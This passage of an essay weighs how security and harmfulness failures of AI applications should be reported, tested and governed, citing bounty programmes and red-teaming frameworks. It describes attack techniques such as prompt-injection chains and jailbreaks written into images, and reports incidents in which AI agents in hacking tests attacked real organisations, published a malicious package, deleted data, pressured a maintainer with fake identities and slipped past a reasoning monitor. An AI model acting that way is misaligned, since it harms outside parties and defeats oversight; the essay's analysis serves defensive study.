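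Microsoft's portal already works partly this way, since it accepts both kinds of report and separates them afterwards. OpenAI transfers reports between its two bounties, which also helps because a finder who picks the wrong one can still reach the right team. But OpenAI's safety bounty excludes content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact. It considers other flaws case by case, and only if they lead directly to user harm and have discrete remedies, so a serious flaw that only retraining could fix might not qualify.

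*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that this leaves too much out. The essay recommends paying for any vulnerability that could cause substantial harm, and lowering the 50% threshold, because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. It also reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six findings, with an average recent payment of $250. Those figures could mean that the rules are too strict, that few people know about the bounty, or that OpenAI's products have few such flaws. The essay calls the last explanation the most likely.

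The stronger claim, that people who find serious safety flaws have nowhere to report them, no longer holds for these companies in general. Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports by email, and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers an open form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats. Google takes content reports inside its products. 0DIN, a Mozilla programme, covers products from several companies and offers $2,500 to $7,500 for making an AI application change data without authorisation. It also accepts reports of some jailbreaks, but not of those that extract information about illicit substances from several Claude models. Outsiders often lack a promise of payment or a public outcome. The largest rewards for jailbreaks are open only to applicants whom Anthropic or OpenAI accepts.

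The newer bounties do the least to support the sharing that Longpre and colleagues want. Anthropic's security rules let researchers report similar vulnerabilities to other companies, but its jailbreak programme requires a non-disclosure agreement, and participants need permission to disclose a jailbreak elsewhere even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty put all prompts and findings under a similar agreement. Secrecy makes sense when a prompt can extract information about biological weapons, but it can also keep a second company from learning that its own model has the same flaw.

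## When should the two be handled together?

A company can use the same process, category, metric or control for security and harmlessness. With a shared process, the same people take in reports and run tests for both. With a shared category, the company records the stolen invoice and the threatening letter as the same kind of failure. A shared metric could be one attack success rate, and a shared control could be one filter that the company expects to stop both kinds of failure.

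People who favour handling the two together argue that one kind of failure often leads to the other, that attackers use the same tricks for both, and that someone harmed by an application doesn't care which team was responsible. Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft have built shared processes that reflect some of this reasoning. The arguments are good, but they support a shared process much better than a shared category or metric.

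### Failures that lead to one another

*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, 2024) warns that companies will miss risks if they manage AI security and safety separately. It points out that a prompt injection can make a model write toxic text. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who uses an injection to get past content filters while stealing a company's training data. Qi and colleagues add that security is often a precondition for safety, because refusal training does little against malicious users who can defeat it.

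The web page that makes a summary abusive is a chain of this kind. Suppose its injection steers the model 4% of the time, and the refusal training and output filter together miss 5% of abusive text. If the two are independent, the abuse reaches the reader with probability

0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002

or 0.2% of the time. A team that tested only injection would report 4%, and a team that tested only the filter would report 5%. Someone has to test the whole application to learn how often readers see abuse. The true figure could also be higher than 0.2%, because text that gets a model to obey a stranger may weaken its refusals too, and separate tests wouldn't reveal this.

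In case B, the second number is 1, so the stranger's chance stays at 4% however good the filter is.

Chains can also start with the model's own behaviour. In slopsquatting, attackers exploit a coding assistant's tendency to invent package names. Useful behaviour can also start a chain. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series were generally better at following users' instructions, and notes that this may also make models easier to jailbreak.

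These chains are a strong reason for security and content specialists to work on the same application and exchange findings, but they don't justify giving both failures one name. Anyone trying to break the chain behind the abusive summary needs to know that it has two links and which of them failed.

### The same tricks and the same tools

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 AI products. The team built an open-source toolkit, PyRIT, that rewrites prompts in various encodings, runs attacks over several turns and scores the replies. Testers supply the goal, so they can use the same tools to try to obtain a threatening letter or a private file.

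Sharing techniques can also reveal weaknesses that one team alone would miss. In one operation, testers found that a model that reads images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when they wrote the instructions on a picture. This matters to a team responsible for an email assistant, because a stranger can email it a picture containing instructions.

But the tools don't provide the test cases. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Nvidia and the security company Lakera, argues that an attack must suit the application, the attacker's goal and the place where the text enters. An attack that doesn't fit will probably fail, which can make the system look more robust than it is. Typing a collection of jailbreaks into a chat window is therefore a weak test of how an assistant handles malicious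 emails.

Harmful outputs and security vulnerabilities are harder to score by the same method. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that when a prompt produces a harmful reply, testers often don't know why it worked, how likely it is to work again, or, if they lack a detailed policy, whether the reply counts as harmful. Traditional vulnerabilities are usually easier to reproduce, explain and rate. In one video application, for example, the team found an outdated component that could give an attacker access to internal resources, and the developers updated it and isolated it from the network. Prompt injection falls between the two, because testers need repeated trials, as they do for harmful text, but can check its effect objectively, as they can for a traditional vulnerability.

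Some harmful outputs occur without anyone tricking the model. Microsoft's testers looked for gender bias in an image generator by writing prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without stating anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Knowing how to attack a model helps little with a test like this.

### One test method, two patterns of results

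Ghosh and colleagues provide the best evidence of what a shared method can do. They tested Nvidia's AI-Q, a research assistant that searches documents and the web and then writes a report. They placed attack text either in the user's request (direct attacks) or in the search results (indirect attacks), and scored the output after the first summary, after a revision and in the final report. They used 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, making 2,310 runs.

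The tests inserted the text directly into the search results, so they didn't need a malicious page that the search would actually find. This made the tests faster and showed which stage of the assistant resisted an attack. It also means the scores don't estimate how often an attacker would succeed in practice.

The scores run from 0 for failure to 1 for complete success. The averages in the last row weight the 8 direct and 14 indirect scenarios equally.

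| Attacks | After the first summary | In the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Indirect | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| All | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The assistant's later stages removed more than half the risk from indirect attacks and none from direct ones. Ghosh and colleagues describe the direct attacks as amplified, but the risk rose by only 0.02, which is too little to mean much. Someone who saw only the combined score would conclude that the later stages gave moderate protection against attacks in general.

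The difference may come from the attacks' goals as well as from the source of the text. Half of the direct scenarios asked for information about making methamphetamine, while many of the indirect ones tried to insert links, false figures or biased advice into an unrelated report. A revision might remove a link simply because it has nothing to do with the topic. Testers could separate the two explanations by using the same goals in direct and indirect scenarios.

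The researchers also tested defences against each problem separately. Against unwanted links and phrases, they added a rule to the instructions for the final stage, which roughly halved the average score, but in every scenario at least one attack still succeeded completely. Against harmful content, they combined prompt rules with a small content classifier, which reduced the success rate across 2,200 attacks from 24.0% to 3.7%. They warn that an overall success rate can hide poor performance on particular types of attack, so even this joint framework gives little support for measuring both problems with a single metric.

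### When the user doesn't care about the cause

Ghosh and colleagues mainly argue that if the purpose of safety is to prevent harm, and security failures cause harm, then safety has to include security. Their examples include an agent that transfers a user's money because of an instruction on a web page, and one that cancels a doctor's appointment after the user asks it to plan his day efficiently. Only the first involves an attacker, but both harm the user.

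The argument works well for a summary that gives the wrong bank account for a supplier. A user who pays that account needs the same help whether a stranger planted the number or the model made a mistake. The company should give users one place to report the problem, without making them work out the cause first. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly advise red teams to start from the possible impact and work backwards to the ways it could happen.

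Sometimes the company can also use the same defence for both problems. If the application compares every new account number with the supplier's stored details, it can catch both the planted number and the mistake. Permission limits also work for both, because they apply regardless of why the model attempted an action. But an injection classifier would catch only the planted number, so some defences remain separate even when the complaint form is shared.

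The argument is weaker when the person harmed isn't a user. In case A, the user gets the letter he wanted, and his former business partner suffers the harm. A company that learned about failures only from its users might never find out about the letter.

### Labels inside a common process

The frameworks share a good deal of work, but all of them keep some separation between the two kinds of failure.

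| Framework | What it shares | What it keeps apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, Cisco | One framework and vocabulary | 19 attackers' objectives and 25 types of harmful content |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Nvidia and Lakera | One method of testing and one list of agent risks | Security and safety datasets |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft | One format for describing findings | Security and safety impacts |
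| Sidhpurwala and colleagues, Red Hat | One risk-management function | Parallel structures for managing each kind of issue |

Cisco's framework divides its 19 objectives into 40 techniques and 112 variants. It separately lists 25 types of harmful content, from hate speech to unauthorised medical advice. Chang and colleagues recommend testing whether various jailbreaks can produce each type of content. This is a sensible way to use the two lists, but crossing all 112 variants with all 25 types would give 2,800 combinations, many of them pointless. For example, an attacker who registers a fake tool to steal data doesn't need the model to write profanity.

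The labels can still be inconsistent or fit poorly. Ghosh and colleagues define safety and security separately, then say they will use the words interchangeably, yet they divide their published data into a security part and a safety part. Microsoft's team recorded the jailbreak with instructions on a picture under MITRE's number for prompt injection, but used the number for jailbreaks when it got a model to take part in a scam. The record for a test of how a chatbot responds to a distressed user lists "defense evasion" as a tactic, although a person in distress isn't trying to evade anything. These records are still useful because they also name the person involved and the harm, which makes them much clearer than a record with only one label for the technique.

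Sidhpurwala and colleagues give practical reasons for separate structures. Security staff know about access control and network protection, while judging harmful content may require ethicists or people who have run content platforms. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also argue that a security vulnerability already exists when someone discovers it, whereas society's view of what is harmful can change after a model's release. This contrast fits ordinary software better than LLMs, because a prompt injection that fails against one version of a model may succeed against the next.

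A shared process for security and harmlessness can also neglect one of them. Qi and colleagues give the example of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration already had risk-management rules for device safety, but these were not enough to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity, so it had to issue guidance on that in 2014.

The two goals can conflict. Qi and colleagues note that adversarial training, which trains a model on hostile inputs, can make the model more robust against attackers but less accurate on ordinary inputs. A company that tracked a single score might not notice this trade-off. The case for handling the two together therefore supports a shared process, and shared controls where they don't depend on the cause of a failure, but it doesn't support merging the categories or the metrics.

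### Agents that attacked outside systems

Failures are hardest to assign to either side when the agent itself does the damage. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had asked the models to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target's computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

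In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.

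Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards believing this. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls the other part of the problem recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

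The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

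Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a mistake, while AISI had deliberately given its agents access. AISI's rate of 9 in 43 isn't a good estimate for other settings, because some of the task prompts were faulty and the runs weren't independent. Later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left online.

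*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the open-source project. AISI's original report explains this only in part. The faulty prompts led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope, but in some runs agents went beyond it even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI also couldn't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

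### Why filters and injection defences don't describe the problem

The companies in Anthropic's report suffered ordinary security breaches, in which an outsider read data without permission and, in one case, deleted it. But the breaches came from how the models pursued a task their testers had given them. No person had chosen those companies as targets, and no stranger had taken control of the models.

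A content filter judges text, and the testers had authorised the models to write attack code. The same command could be legitimate against the fictional target but a crime against a real company, depending on who owned the computer. Case B similarly depended on who was entitled to the invoice.

Anthropic reports that the classifiers it uses with Claude Fable 5 to block hacking would have stopped the attacks in the three incidents it studied in depth. Testers had switched such safeguards off, as they usually do when measuring what a model can do. These classifiers can prevent the harm by blocking hacking in general, without having to detect that the model has exceeded its authority.

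Defences against injection also address a different problem. Training a model to rank instructions by source wouldn't have helped, because the task came from the testers, who had the authority to set it. CaMeL protects the model that writes the plan from untrusted text, but here that model was the problem. AISI's incident is a partial exception, because an agent tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. An injection defence could have protected those tools, but it wouldn't have changed the agent's behaviour.

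One reply is that these were simply failures of containment. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem on 21 July, in which several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, calls OpenAI's case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's.

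Containment is probably the most dependable defence, but it isn't enough on its own for agents that need the internet to do their work. Their safety also depends on how the model behaves, which developers can improve. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show how they would behave in a real one.

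These incidents are the best argument for a common process. AISI's security team discovered the attack by noticing data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Security staff could isolate the machines, but they needed alignment researchers, who study whether models act as people intend, to investigate why the agents behaved this way. AISI is examining the incident from both perspectives. A test of threatening letters would have contributed little to either investigation, so cooperating with alignment researchers differs from merging security with content moderation.

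### Treating models as possible insider risks

A company could also plan for such failures by treating its agents as possible insider risks, as it would any employee with access to important systems.

The insider view is useful for agents because companies already limit trusted employees' actions without first deciding whether those employees are careless, deceived or dishonest. The same limits can apply to an agent that deletes a database by mistake, one that follows instructions in a stranger's email and one that attacks an outside system to finish its task. The view therefore supports shared controls on an agent's actions. It helps much less with the threatening letter, because the user is entitled to request it and send it from his own account.

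The comparison with employees also has limits. A company can run many copies of one model, and a weakness in it may appear in all of them, whereas a careless employee is usually one person. A supervisor also cannot rely on the agent's own explanation. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on that reasoning and treated the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

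A company can cut off an insider's access only after somebody notices what the insider is doing. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.
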